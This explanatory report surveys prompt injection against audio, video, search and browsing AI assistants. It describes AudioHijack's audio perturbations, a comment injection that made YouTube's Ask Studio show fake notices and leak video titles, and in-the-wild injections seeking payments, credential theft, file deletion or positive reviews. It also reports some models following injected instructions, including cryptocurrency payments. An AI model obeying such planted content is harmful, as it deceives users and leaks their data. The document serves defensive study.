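*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes AudioHijack, a method for altering recordings so that a model behaves as the attacker wants while a person hears only what seems to be natural echo. The method starts with an ordinary clip of speech, music or other sound and makes many small adjustments, checking after each round whether the model has become more likely to begin its reply with words the attacker has chosen. The model then continues from those words as if they reflected the user's wishes. The attacker doesn't know what the user will ask,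 so the method trains each clip against many different requests.

The researchers tested 13 models that take audio directly. Average success rates ranged from 79% to 96% across six kinds of misbehaviour, including refusing the user's request, giving a phishing link and misusing tools such as email. These rates were measured on user requests not used to train the attack. The researchers named online videos as one way to reach a victim.

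The attack works less often on a longer video, at least for a model that takes in the whole recording. Altering 15 seconds of a one-minute clip made Google's small open model Gemma-3n act as if it couldn't hear the audio in 97% of trials. With a ten-minute clip, altering 15 seconds worked in 58% of trials and altering 30 seconds worked in 89%.

The main limit is that the attacker needs the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, to calculate the adjustments, and Google doesn't release the weights of its Gemini models. An attacker could build a clip on an open model and hope that it also works on a closed one. Chen and colleagues had some success with this on commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral, but those agents were closely related to the open models. When the clip came from a smaller Mistral model with the same audio component, success rates on the larger one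 ranged from 14% for phishing links to 65% for refusing requests. This is weak evidence about Gemini, which is less closely related to any of the models used to build those clips.

In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked live voice assistants by playing hostile audio while the user spoke. They didn't need access to the model's weights. Some instructions were beyond the range of human hearing, some sounded like background noise, and others were audible but hard to understand because they were very fast or in a dialect or foreign language. In a simulated phone environment, the attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in an average of 69% of trials.

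That result doesn't carry over directly to recorded video, but the third group of attacks might, since a viewer could easily ignore a few seconds of speech in a language they don't know. The team's defence would be harder to transfer because it assumes that only the user's voice can be trusted, and a video doesn't normally include the user's voice. The defence separates overlapping voices and checks whether the instructions come from a consistent speaker. It also produced more false positives when several people were talking, as they do in an interview.

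### Comments and the Ask Studio case

Of these channels, only comments let an attacker target someone else's video without appearing in it or getting access to the uploader's account. Ask Studio, the AI assistant in YouTube Studio, the dashboard where creators manage their channels, can summarise viewers' comments. In May 2026, the security researcher javoriuski (2026) described an attack on it in *Leaking YouTube Creators Private Videos*. Posing as YouTube support staff, the researcher left a comment telling the assistant to put an official-looking notice at the top of its summary. This worked after a few attempts at the wording. The creator would see what appeared to be an important message from YouTube, with no sign that a stranger had written it.

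A creator who sees such a strange comment might become suspicious, so an attacker can first post something like "Nice video!" and later edit it to contain the instruction. According to javoriuski, YouTube doesn't notify creators again when someone edits a comment, so they have no particular reason to go back to it.

The attack could work even if the creator didn't think to ask about comments. YouTube Studio displays suggested prompts, and clicking one in the comments tab sent the comments, including the planted instruction, to the model.

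Google first replied that this was not a security bug, that the attack "required social engineering", and that it would not track the issue. The researcher objected that social engineering means tricking someone into trusting the attacker, whereas here the creator never deals with the attacker. The creator trusts Google's assistant, which presents the attacker's words as its own.

The researcher then changed the comment so that it told Ask Studio to add a verification link with the title of one of the channel's videos in the web address. When the creator clicked the link, the attacker's server received the title. Ask Studio has access to all the videos on a creator's channel, including private ones, and a private video's title can reveal an unannounced project or something personal. The post doesn't specify whether the title in the demonstration came from a private video, and the attack didn't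 expose the video itself.

Google's answer, in the researcher's summary, was "Still not a bug."

The researcher's argument is stronger than Google's. Google has a point, because the creator must click a link, and persuading people to click things is a standard part of social engineering. Rehberger's attack on AI Studio didn't require a click. But people are usually told to avoid social engineering by checking who sent the message, and this message really did come from YouTube's assistant. It was convincing because the model followed instructions in a comment. Calling the attack social engineering describes only its last step and leaves out that failure.

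The account comes from the researcher alone, who reports no success rate. The researcher also paraphrases most of Google's reasoning, so the account may omit some of Google's arguments.

The remedy, which the researcher calls "pretty straightforward", is to pass comments to the model as untrusted data, with clear role boundaries. This is sensible but probably not enough, because role tags had little effect on some models in the experiments by Ye and colleagues. Refusing to display links to outside sites would have stopped the leak even if the model still followed the comment's instructions, but it would not have removed the fake notice.

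Neither javoriuski's post nor YouTube's help page for Ask Studio, as it stood on 22 November 2026, mentions a fix. The page still lists "Summarize comments" as a suggested prompt. Creators can also select draft, private or unlisted videos and ask the assistant for feedback on them. YouTube states that the assistant never accesses private data from other channels, which limits what one attack could reveal.

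Ask Studio now also handles support questions about policy strikes and appeals over advertising income, and it can connect a creator to a human agent. A creator who is used to getting such news from Ask Studio may be more likely to believe a fake urgent message from "YouTube support."

### What Ask YouTube reads

YouTube also has an assistant for viewers called Ask YouTube, a name that covers two products. One is a button below a video that lets viewers ask questions about what they are watching. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that more than 140 million people used it in June 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google To Bring New Video Understanding Tech To Ask YouTube*. The other, which YouTube (2026) announced in May, is a conversational version of YouTube search that answers questions with a mix of text, long videos and Shorts.

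YouTube describes only in general terms what either product reads. It says the models behind the button below videos "draw on info from YouTube and the web". The search version uses YouTube content and real-time information from the web, and YouTube says it ranks clips by relevance, engagement and quality. A web page may therefore be able to influence either product's answers about videos, so the routes from the previous section apply here too. YouTube doesn't say whether either product reads comments. Search Engine Journal noted in September that YouTube's help page didn't explain how the watch-page assistant analyses the video itself.

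More is known about what comes next. On 1 September 2026, Doshi and Lučić (2026), in *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini*, announced a system that lets the model decide which parts of a video to inspect. Under the older method, Gemini receives the whole video at a fixed rate. With the new one, it works in a loop:

1. It reads the user's question and decides which part of the video is likely to help.
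2. It loads that part as frames, audio or transcript, and chooses how closely to sample it.
3. It examines the result, then either answers or loads something else.

Google reports that this cuts the number of tokens by up to 88% and improves accuracy by up to 7%. The system was available to developers at launch, and Google said it would power the watch-page version of Ask YouTube "in the coming months".

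Doshi and Lučić don't discuss prompt injection, so the effect on security has to be inferred. The new system could help by ignoring most of a long video, since an instruction in minute 40 can't influence an answer if the model only loads minute 12. But it can also examine more closely a moment that the older method would have sampled once or missed, which makes brief on-screen text easier to read. Text in one segment might also influence which segment the model loads next, much as a planted web page can affect a search assistant's later queries.

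A system with access to several channels could also check them against each other. Rehberger's instruction appeared in the transcript, but nobody spoke it, so comparing the transcript with the audio would have exposed the mismatch. Google has not said that Gemini makes this comparison.

Google has published nothing about defending Ask YouTube against prompt injection, or about any defence specific to video. Its 2025 post on Gemini's layered defence describes general measures, such as classifiers and the removal of suspicious web addresses, but doesn't explain how they apply to a spoken sentence or a caption. The help pages for Ask YouTube tell users to double-check important information and not to rely on the answers for medical, legal or financial advice. This is reasonable advice about errors, but it offers little protection against a planted instruction the viewer can't see.

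### Steering the model back to the user

Researchers have begun to test defences for these channels. *ARGUS* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, December 2025) describes one that works inside the model, so the same method can handle pictures, video and sound.

They first built a set of attacks by placing a block of text beside an original picture, inserting a three-second clip of written text into a video, and inserting computer-generated speech into audio. In the final test, each instruction was to ignore everything else and print a particular random string. An attack succeeded if the string appeared in the model's answer.

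ARGUS depends on the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each of its layers produces. The researchers recorded activations for the answer the user wanted and for the answer the attacker wanted, then trained a probe to tell them apart. In most layers, the probe was almost always right. So the models' activations clearly showed whose instruction they were following, even when it was the attacker's.

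The probe can also be used to change the model's behaviour. Let a be the activations at one layer, and let w and b be the probe's learned weights and offset. The score w·a + b is positive when the model appears to be following the attacker and negative when it appears to be following the user. ARGUS replaces a with a − αw, which pushes the score towards the user's side. The strength of the push is

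α = max(0, (w·a + b + τ) / ‖w‖²)

where τ is a safety margin. This is the smallest push that brings the score down to −τ. If the score is already that low, α is zero and the activations stay as they are. The first token of each answer gets a fixed push instead, to start the model in the right direction.

Pushing too hard, or in certain directions, made the models worse at answering questions. The researchers therefore found several directions that separated the two behaviours and searched for the mixture that best preserved correct answers. They also added a detector so that ARGUS intervenes only when it finds an injection. A final filter replaces the answer with a refusal if the model still seems to be following the attacker's instructions.

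The table gives results for 1,000 test items of each kind. In each cell, the first figure is the share of items in which the model carried out the injected instruction, and the second is the share in which it answered the user's question correctly.

| Defence | Images | Video | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% / 30.9% | 28.2% / 25.4% | 12.6% / 45.6% |
| Warning about injection in the system's instructions | 10.7% / 38.2% | 26.9% / 25.4% | 27.9% / 7.5% |
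| Random noise added to the media | 7.6% / 34.3% | 9.6% / 18.7% | 0.0% / 42.8% |
| AI editing to remove the instruction | 0.0% / 48.5% | 1.5% / 32.5% | Not tested |
| Training the model on attacks | 2.3% / 41.1% | 1.6% / 35.9% | 1.4% / 55.8% |
| ARGUS | 0.1% / 46.3% | 0.1% / 37.8% | 0.0% / 58.0% |

Without any attack or defence, the models answered 49.6% of image questions, 37.6% of video questions and 65.7% of audio questions correctly. ARGUS recovered all of the lost accuracy on video but not on audio, and it added 3 to 6 milliseconds per item. Editing the instruction out worked slightly better on images, but it took about 13 seconds per image and more than nine minutes per video. The warning more than doubled the attack's success on audio. Lu and colleagues suspect that it drew the model's attention to the planted instruction.

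These results are good, but the test was narrow. Each item contained one user request and one injected instruction, and the models were small and open, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The attacks were also fixed in advance and not designed to get around ARGUS. A company could use the method only on a model whose activations it can change. Google could do this with Gemini, but an app that rents someone else's model could not.

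*Erase the Injected Region* (Hong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) later tested ARGUS on another small open model, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. ARGUS still blocked nearly every audio attack, but the model answered only 33.1% of users' questions correctly when an attack was present, compared with 59.4% on clean audio. The final filter also refused many harmless requests. The version of ARGUS trained on audio rejected 96% of the model's answers to a set of school maths problems that contained no attack. This would be a serious fault in a video assistant, because an attacker who couldn't control the summary might still be able to prevent the viewer from getting one.

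Hong and colleagues were promoting their own method, ERASE, so they had an interest in finding weaknesses in ARGUS. On images and video, their results for ARGUS were much closer to those on clean media. ERASE instead retrains the model. The researchers give one copy of the model the attacked recording and train it to predict the same words as an unchanged copy, which is given the same recording with the injected speech silenced. For images, they cover the planted text with a white patch, and for video they use black frames. After training, the model needs no help finding the injection.

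On the same audio test, ERASE blocked every attack and the model answered 60.1% of questions correctly, almost the same as the undefended model's score on clean recordings. But ERASE's training relies on the planted instruction occupying its own stretch of the recording, which the researchers can blank out without losing anything useful. AudioHijack works its instruction into the sound of the original speech or music, so silencing the altered part would also silence the original. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that instructions can overlap with useful content, and they have not tested ERASE against adaptive attacks.

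## How common are injected instructions on the public web?

Injected instructions are rare on the public web. Most that researchers have found seem intended to interfere with or turn away AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies.

The most detailed count uses Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion addresses from its October 2025 snapshot and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The pages belonged to 285 of 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly a website).

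The researchers also searched Censys and Shodan, two services that index internet-connected machines, which brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. They retrieved only matching pages from those services, so the extra cases help describe injections but don't show how common they are.

### Finding them by keyword

The team collected phrases typical of prompt injection from earlier research and varied the verbs and nouns to get 3,963 search phrases. Searching Common Crawl for these phrases produced 27,860 matches, fewer than half of which were real injections. The rest came from pages such as tutorials, code samples and news articles about prompt injection.

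The researchers took 1,000 characters of text around each match, grouped similar matches, and inspected the groups to separate text that worked as an instruction to an AI system from text that only described such an instruction. Two reviewers divided the work, and the team cross-checked a sample of 200 decisions from each.

The team accepted every match in an HTTP header as genuine without reviewing it. Headers are technical notes that a server sends with a page and that browsers don't display. They account for 7,887 of the 15,387 injections, so the manual checks cover only about half of the total. The shortcut is reasonable, since site owners have little honest reason to use a header to tell a model to ignore its instructions.

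A newer scan suggests that such headers are still unusual. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026), a study for the security company Signals Corps, covered 217 million responses from Common Crawl's September 2026 crawl. Of the 7,959 sites that sent a header written for AI systems, only 30 attempted an injection, and 22 of those were pranks. Most of the other sites only pointed AI agents to another file.

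### Who plants them, and why

Site operators planted 81% of the injections in Common Crawl, on 179 hosts. Another 18% were in material that outsiders posted on a platform, such as job advertisements, and under 2% were in comments and other user posts. However, user posts carried the injections on 81 of the 285 hosts, more than a quarter. An operator can put the same text on thousands of pages at once, while a commenter usually reaches one page at a time.

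Much of the injected text is copied. Khodayari and colleagues grouped the injections into 363 templates, 54 of which cover 95% of cases. One template, which tells the model to repeat a fixed piece of text forever, appears on 1,018 of the 2,042 hosts in the combined data. Almost the same number of hosts send an X-LLM header, so these are probably the same sites, perhaps run by one operator or using the same server software. The number of people planting injections may therefore be much smaller than the number of sites.

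The researchers sorted the injections by apparent aim. Some had more than one, so the rows add up to more than the total.

| Aim | Injections | Hosts | Typical instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 | Produce random numbers or endless repetition |
| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | 1,795 | Don't train on this page or reuse this profile |
| Expose AI bots | 3,096 | 245 | Include a particular phrase in a job application |
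| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Drop the current task and do something else |
| Improve someone's reputation | 1,521 | 139 | Recommend this product or cite this page |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 | Reveal the provider's instructions or secret keys |

The reputation row matters most for AI search because these injections mainly target systems that search and summarise. They include 1,040 attempts to promote content or a product, 502 demands for positive reviews and 48 attempts to promote a job candidate. Another 542 were instructions to cite a page as an authority, but these came from only two hosts. These figures exclude the search marketers described earlier, who publish flattering lists without any instructions.

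Injections were less common on the 10,000 most popular domains and more concentrated on domains ranked between 100,000 and one million. That should keep many of them out of answers to popular questions, where their pages compete with those of better-known sites. Job listings and shopping were among the exceptions, with higher rates even on some highly ranked sites. Someone asking an AI assistant to compare products may therefore be more exposed than the overall average suggests.

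### Hidden text and how long it stays

The researchers classed about 87% of the injections as invisible to people visiting the pages. About 70% were in places that browsers don't display, such as headers, metadata and comments in the page's code. Most of the others used styling to hide text in the page itself, for instance by matching the text's colour to the background, covering it with another element or shrinking it.

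The 87% may be slightly too high. The team counted text as hidden if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, the minimum that accessibility guidelines recommend for ordinary text. Text just below that limit is faint but still readable.

Many injections had been in place for a long time. The researchers looked up older copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. An injection was already present in 66% of the copies from a year earlier, 77% of those from six months earlier and 93% of those from three months earlier.

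These figures come from looking back at pages that still had an injection in October 2025, so they leave out any that site owners had already removed. When the team revisited pages in January 2026 to check visibility, about 34% of the injections in ordinary page elements were gone. Some had been in job listings that were no longer active. The long-lived injections may be mostly in headers and site templates that nobody has a reason to change.

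### Do models follow them?

To test whether the injections worked, the researchers picked 100 with different wording and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received each page in four formats, which made 5,200 runs, and the researchers checked every answer by hand. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 runs (1.6%), and how often they did so depended heavily on the format.

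| Format | What the model receives | Followed the injection | Run failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | The words, without the page's code | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | The page's code, including styling and comments | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Browser snapshot | A structured outline of the page as displayed | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response | Everything the server sent, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Plain text is the riskiest format because it removes the evidence that somebody hid the instruction. In HTML, a model can detect that a sentence is inside an element the browser doesn't display, which is a good reason to distrust it. Without the markup, the sentence looks like any other on the page.

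In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) describes a fake council page he published about bin collections, which contained six instructions for AI assistants, most of them hidden. Text-extraction software dropped the two that were in a code comment and an image description. The other four reached the model as ordinary text, including white text on a white background. A person reading the page saw that the subscription cost £52. The model also received an instruction, further down the page, to tell the user it was free.

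Plain text therefore removes some injections and disguises others. Some of the 100 test injections probably never reached the models in that format, so the rate for those that did may be higher than 3.9%.

The low rates for HTML and raw responses need a different correction. Pages in these formats are much longer, and some were too long for the models to process, especially the small ones. When a model produced no usable answer, the run still counted as an unsuccessful injection, even though the model hadn't resisted it. Leaving out these runs raises the HTML rate only to about 1.4% and the raw-response rate to about 0.3%. So they don't explain most of the gap with plain text, unless the pages that were too long also had unusually effective injections.

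Small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, followed the injection most often, in 4.2% of runs overall and 8.0% with plain text. Large open models followed it in 1.2% of runs, compared with 0.6% for both the medium-sized open models and the two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini. With plain text, the rates for these three groups were between 2.4% and 3.4%. The large models' higher overall rate may have little to do with size. There were only 14 successful injections in 1,200 runs, and the group included Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model from 2024, while most of the medium-sized models were newer.

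The closed models also pointed out the injection most often, in 25.1% of runs, compared with 4.8% for small models. But in six runs a model identified the malicious instruction and followed it anyway. Some switched to German or adopted the style specified on the page, and others produced the requested output with a warning about the page. The paper doesn't establish why. A likely explanation is that writing a warning doesn't remove the instruction from the context, and nothing in these tests stopped the model from continuing after it noticed the problem.

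These rates describe injections that people have actually planted, and about 99% of those are crude instructions to abandon the task. Chang and colleagues got much higher rates when they disguised an instruction as part of the user's task, so the 1.6% rate is weak evidence of how often a careful attacker would succeed. A summary also can't show whether an agent would act on what it had read.

The user's trust in the page can also matter. In October 2026, Andrews tested Claude models in Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, with instructions placed in headers. The models detected the instructions and didn't follow them by default. When the user's request told them to follow the site's directions, they did so in seven of nine runs.

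### Google's scan and the Unit 42 cases

Google published its own scan of Common Crawl in April 2026. Software first searched for common injection phrases, then Gemini classified each one as fitting the page's subject or looking out of place, and people reviewed the results. Using Gemini saves the reviewers a great deal of reading, but it exposes the model to hostile instructions that it might follow. An injection that caused Gemini to classify it as harmless could be missed unless the reviewers also checked the pages Gemini had cleared.

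Google found a similar mix of motives. Some injections were pranks, such as one telling AI assistants to tweet like a bird. Others asked for useful context in summaries, promoted a business or tried to keep AI agents away. One injection meant to keep agents away sent them to a page that never finished loading, apparently to waste their resources.

SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* describes malicious instructions to collect credentials and email them to an attacker, and others to delete every file on the user's machine. Google thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work. It found few signs that attackers were using the more advanced methods researchers had published in 2025. Most of the examples looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners.

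The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no totals, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands. Three months is also too short to establish a trend.

In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported more worrying cases from the company's own monitoring. The most elaborate was a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and fake customer comments. It contained 24 attempts to get an AI ad checker to approve the page. The attacker hid some with styling, encoded others, repeated the command in several languages and used a script to add text after the page had loaded. A filter that missed just one attempt could have let the attack through. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of this kind of attack working on an ad checker in use.

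Two of its twelve other cases tried to influence what AI systems recommend. A site impersonating a betting company called itself the only trusted source in visible text at the bottom of the page, and a spa's website used hidden text to demand a glowing review. Other pages tried to make agents send $5,000 through PayPal or buy running shoes or a subscription.

Unit 42's severity ratings can make the threat look more advanced than it is, because they are based on an instruction's intended effect, not its chance of success. A hidden line telling an AI to delete its database is rated critical, although it is very similar to the commands Google thought were unlikely to work. Unit 42 classified 14.2% of injections as attempts to destroy data and 28.6% as attempts only to produce irrelevant output.

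The two studies also differ on how often injections are hidden. Unit 42 found that visible text was the most common delivery method, at 37.8%, whereas Khodayari and colleagues classed 87% of injections as invisible. This is partly because Unit 42's list of methods doesn't include headers, which are always invisible and make up half of the other study's cases.

Forcepoint, a security company, published examples of injected instructions in the same week as Google. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, but Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and suspected that organised tools were behind them.

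By July there was stronger evidence that attackers were organised. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reported that the security company Zscaler had found a website offering a fake Python library. The site used search-engine tricks to attract visitors and contained hidden instructions for AI agents to pay a small "license fee" in cryptocurrency. Zscaler linked the attacker to ten code repositories connected with similar sites.

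In Zscaler's isolated test, 4 of 26 models made the payment, including Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacker's wallet had received some money, but never the amount the site requested, so there is no sign that an agent outside the test had paid.

### What the scans miss

All these figures are probably underestimates, and some of the gaps in the data directly affect search and video products. Common Crawl skips pages behind a login and sites that disallow crawlers, so it contains little social media. Google said in April that it would cover social media in a separate study, but it doesn't appear to have published one as of early December 2026. Until it does, there is no comparable count of injected instructions in the posts that Google has been adding to its AI search results.

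Video is another gap in this research. Khodayari and colleagues searched only text from web pages and servers, so they would have missed instructions spoken aloud or shown on screen. Neither they nor Google set out to examine transcripts or comments on video platforms. In the Ask Studio attack, a comment produced a fake YouTube notice, which shows that injection through comments can work, but nobody has published a count of how often people try it.

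A site can also show an injection only to AI crawlers and send everyone else, including Common Crawl, a clean page. Andrews found 139 sites that sent a header recording whether they had classified the visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of them had classified Common Crawl's crawler as one. This doesn't show that the sites changed the page, but they had the information needed to do so.

Finally, a keyword search finds only the wording it looks for, so it can miss instructions in other languages, encoded text and requests that sound like a normal part of the page. This is a serious weakness because OpenAI has found that the most effective attacks increasingly resemble ordinary persuasion. The scans are best at finding text that openly tells a model to ignore its instructions, which attackers who want to stay unnoticed have good reason to avoid.

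## How do providers keep a model from obeying hostile content?

Providers screen outside content before the model reads it, mark it as untrusted, and train the model not to follow instructions in it. In November 2026, Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* described the order of these steps for Gemini tasks such as browsing websites. Classifiers first scan search results, web pages, emails and files for planted instructions. Content that passes goes to the planner, the model that decides what to do next. As Gemini reads that content, further checks look for signs of injection. Google acknowledges that no detector catches every attempt, so rules outside the model then restrict which links Gemini can open.

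Google's account gives no detection rates for these steps. Its list of scanned material also leaves out video transcripts and comments, although the classifiers may cover them.

Microsoft (2025) divides defences into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. Almost all safeguards that act on a model's input are probabilistic, and Microsoft describes deterministic detection of indirect prompt injection as an open research problem. Providers therefore have to weigh the attacks each safeguard stops against the harmless content it blocks.

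### Withholding suspect pages

A search system can keep a suspicious page out of the model's context. In 2025 Google described doing this with emails and files in Gemini. If classifiers found malicious instructions in some of the retrieved items, Gemini dropped those and answered from the rest. If every item looked malicious, it gave no answer.

Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *SearchInject*, applied the idea to search results. Five of the six researchers work at Google, but SearchInject is a research experiment, not a description of a Google product. For each query, it gives every candidate page a score based on five features:

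- **r, relevance:** how well the page matches the query, according to the search system.
- **a, search abuse:** signs that someone wrote the page to rank well, such as a title packed with the query's words, heavy repetition or text copied from another source.
- **i, instruction likelihood:** how closely the page's wording resembles planted instructions, judged from short runs of words and characters.
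- **ar and ir:** relevance multiplied by each of the two warning signs. These let a warning sign count for more, or for less, on a page that matches the query closely.

The filter combines the features by logistic regression, a standard way of turning several signals into one score between 0 and 1:

s = σ(b + β₁r + β₂a + β₃i + β₄ar + β₅ir)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and the weights β and the offset b come from training on examples of clean and planted pages. The researchers used a separate set of 154 queries to choose the threshold above which to withhold a page. They picked the one that caught the most planted pages while withholding no more than 0.5% of clean ones. This threshold, about 0.974, caught 80.4% of the planted pages in that set.

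To answer a query, the system retrieves the 100 best matches and works down the list, skipping any page that scores above the threshold, until it has accepted ten. The model therefore usually still gets ten pages even when the filter removes some.

The researchers tested the filter on 300 new queries in a collection of 5,183 scientific abstracts. For each query they built four kinds of planted page, making 1,200 cases. With BM25, a standard method of ranking pages by keyword, the planted page reached the top ten in 94% of cases without the filter and 16% with it.

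| Planted page | How it attracts the search system | In the top ten without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title stuffing | Repeats the query's main terms in the title and first sentence | 100% | 8.3% |
| Doorway | Opens with a summary written for the query | 100% | 23.0% |
| Near duplicate | Copies most of a relevant abstract | 76.3% | 19.7% |
| Hidden metadata | Puts the query's terms in fields that the search system indexes but that aren't in the main text | 100% | 12.3% |

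The 1,200 cases came from only 300 queries, so the researchers also calculated a cautious 95% interval for the overall reduction, which runs from 63 to 94 percentage points. Two other retrieval methods gave similar results. The filter barely affected the ranking of clean pages, and the largest change was 0.0018 on a quality scale from 0 to 1.

Neither warning sign worked as well alone. A filter that looked only for instructions let the planted page through in 42% of cases, averaged across the three retrieval methods. One that looked only for search abuse cut this to 14% but lowered ranking quality by 0.11, probably because legitimate pages about a subject also repeat its main terms. The comparison is rough because the researchers didn't set the filters to the same false-positive rate. They also didn't establish whether the two multiplied features help.

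Planted instructions that read like ordinary questions were the hardest to catch. With one retrieval method, requests to judge the sentiment of a text still got through in half the cases.

The test was also easier than the web. The researchers had developed the filter using all four kinds of page, and nobody revised the pages to get around it. Scientific abstracts have no links, page layout or publisher's reputation, which could help either an attacker or the filter. None of the three retrieval methods used a modern embedding model, so the test doesn't show how the filter would perform against the trigger fragments that Chang and colleagues developed.

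It also doesn't show that the filter makes attacks fail. In a follow-up, Zhou and colleagues gave two small open models search results for 104 cases in which the planted page had reached the top five. The filter removed the planted instruction in 83 of them. But automated checks confirmed no case in which either model followed the instruction, even without the filter, so the filter had no confirmed successes to prevent.

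### When almost every page is clean

Injected instructions are so rare that most of the pages that even an accurate filter withholds will be clean. Suppose a filter screens a million pages from a general crawl, and about 8 of them contain an injection, the rate found in Common Crawl. The filter catches 80% of the pages containing an injection and wrongly withholds 0.6% of clean ones, which is close to SearchInject's performance. It will catch about 6 of the 8 and withhold about 6,000 clean pages, so only about one withheld page in 940 will be an attack.

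Better detection would hardly change this, because a filter that caught all 8 would still withhold 6,000 clean pages. The false-positive rate matters much more, and it is hard to keep at its target. SearchInject's threshold met the 0.5% limit on the queries used to choose it, but on new queries the filter withheld 0.59% to 0.65% of clean pages.

However, planted pages are probably more common among the results an assistant reads than in a crawl, because people who plant instructions for AI search want the system to retrieve their pages. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much more common they are. For half of the withheld pages to be attacks, about 1 in 134 screened pages would have to be planted, which is more than 900 times the rate in the crawl.

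A wrongly withheld page may not matter much to someone asking a question. If errors are independent, an answer based on ten pages will lose at least one clean page about 6% of the time, and the next result will take its place. The site's owner may suffer more. Zhou and colleagues point out that a low average error rate can hide repeated errors against a single publisher, whose pages might rarely reach the model. Pages about prompt injection are also at risk. They caused many of the false matches in Khodayari and colleagues' keyword search, and a strict filter could remove some of the best sources for someone researching the subject.

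### Cleaning hidden text

A provider can remove the parts of a page that a human visitor wouldn't see, instead of withholding the whole page. This is attractive because the software only has to check whether a sentence is visible, not whether it is hostile. In its guidance for developers, Microsoft recommends "prompt sanitization" as one layer of defense. For their own products, Google and Anthropic describe scanning for hidden instructions rather than deleting all hidden text.

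There are good reasons not to delete all hidden text. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz et al., 2025), a study by Perplexity and Purdue University, notes that ordinary websites hide text to help people who use screen readers and put security tokens in hidden form fields. An assistant that fills in forms may need some of this. It can also be difficult to decide which text is visible. For example, the software in Saxton's test kept white text on a white background.

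Removing hidden text does not stop instructions in visible text, which are the hardest to detect. When Zhang and colleagues tested a range of models as detectors, average accuracy was about 92% for instructions in hidden form fields and about 75% for instructions they had worked into a visible paragraph. Removing hidden text therefore helps most against attacks that classifiers already catch fairly well.

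### Classifiers

Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic all report using classifiers in their products, but they respond differently when one flags something. Google's classifiers remove the suspicious item. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* describes scanning all untrusted content that enters Claude's context, including manipulated images and deceptive buttons or menus, and adjusting Claude's behaviour when a classifier flags something. OpenAI blocks attacks with several automated monitors, partly because it can quickly update the monitors when it discovers a new attack.

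Microsoft trained its Prompt Shields classifier on known attacks in several languages. It uses the classifier internally and offers it to other developers. The classifier only flags suspected attacks, so each developer's application has to block the content or take some other action.

A classifier trained on known attacks needs regular updating. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google does this for Gemini in Gmail, Docs and its other office products. Google collects new attacks from its own testers, outside researchers and public reports, and reproduces each one. Software then generates variations, and Google uses some to retrain the classifiers and keeps others for testing. For an urgent attack, Google can first add a simple text-matching rule, which is faster than retraining. It measures each improvement by simulating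 attacks with the defence on and then off. Gavish reports that attacks now succeed less often but gives no figures.

Perplexity's work is easier to inspect. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) found that before Perplexity launched its Comet browser, the browser's assistant often obeyed page text disguised as a system message or a user's request, which gave the company reason to build a detector. To make their test realistic, Zhang and colleagues drew on 100,000 anonymised tool outputs from a browser agent with millions of users. They made 14,719 sample pages and gave the clean ones "distractors", harmless features that resemble attacks. Average accuracy across the models tested fell from about 90% on pages with no distractors to 81% on pages with three.

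The BrowseSafe detector works in several steps:

1. The system flags every tool that can bring in outside content, such as one that opens a web page or reads an email.
2. When a flagged tool returns something, the system extracts the raw content and ignores any summary that an AI has added, because hostile text may already have influenced the summary.
3. It splits long pages into chunks, and a small model checks them in parallel while the agent plans its next step. This keeps the delay short.
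4. If any chunk looks malicious, the system withholds the whole page.
5. The agent receives a placeholder explaining that the system blocked the content, so that it can change course and tell the user. The placeholder leaves out the details, since these could influence the agent or help the attacker improve the next attempt.

Zhang and colleagues also propose sending uncertain cases to a slower reasoning model. The Decoder describes this as part of a three-level defence.

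BrowseSafe caught 84% of attacks on the test pages. The researchers aimed for a false-positive rate of 1%, but their published scores imply a little under 2%. The clean pages were deliberately difficult, so the false-positive rate on ordinary pages may be lower. BrowseSafe took less than a second per page. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, now an old model, took 23 to 36 seconds and caught about 80% of attacks in its reasoning modes. Sonnet also refused to assess hundreds of the 3,680 test pages. The researchers counted each refusal as a detection, which is generous if the page was clean.

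The training data still limited what BrowseSafe could recognise. Its overall score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, fell from 0.905 to 0.788 when the researchers tested it on ways of placing an instruction that they had left out of training. New websites caused no such drop. BrowseSafe also doesn't check images, and it can miss an attack split across chunks if each part looks harmless on its own.

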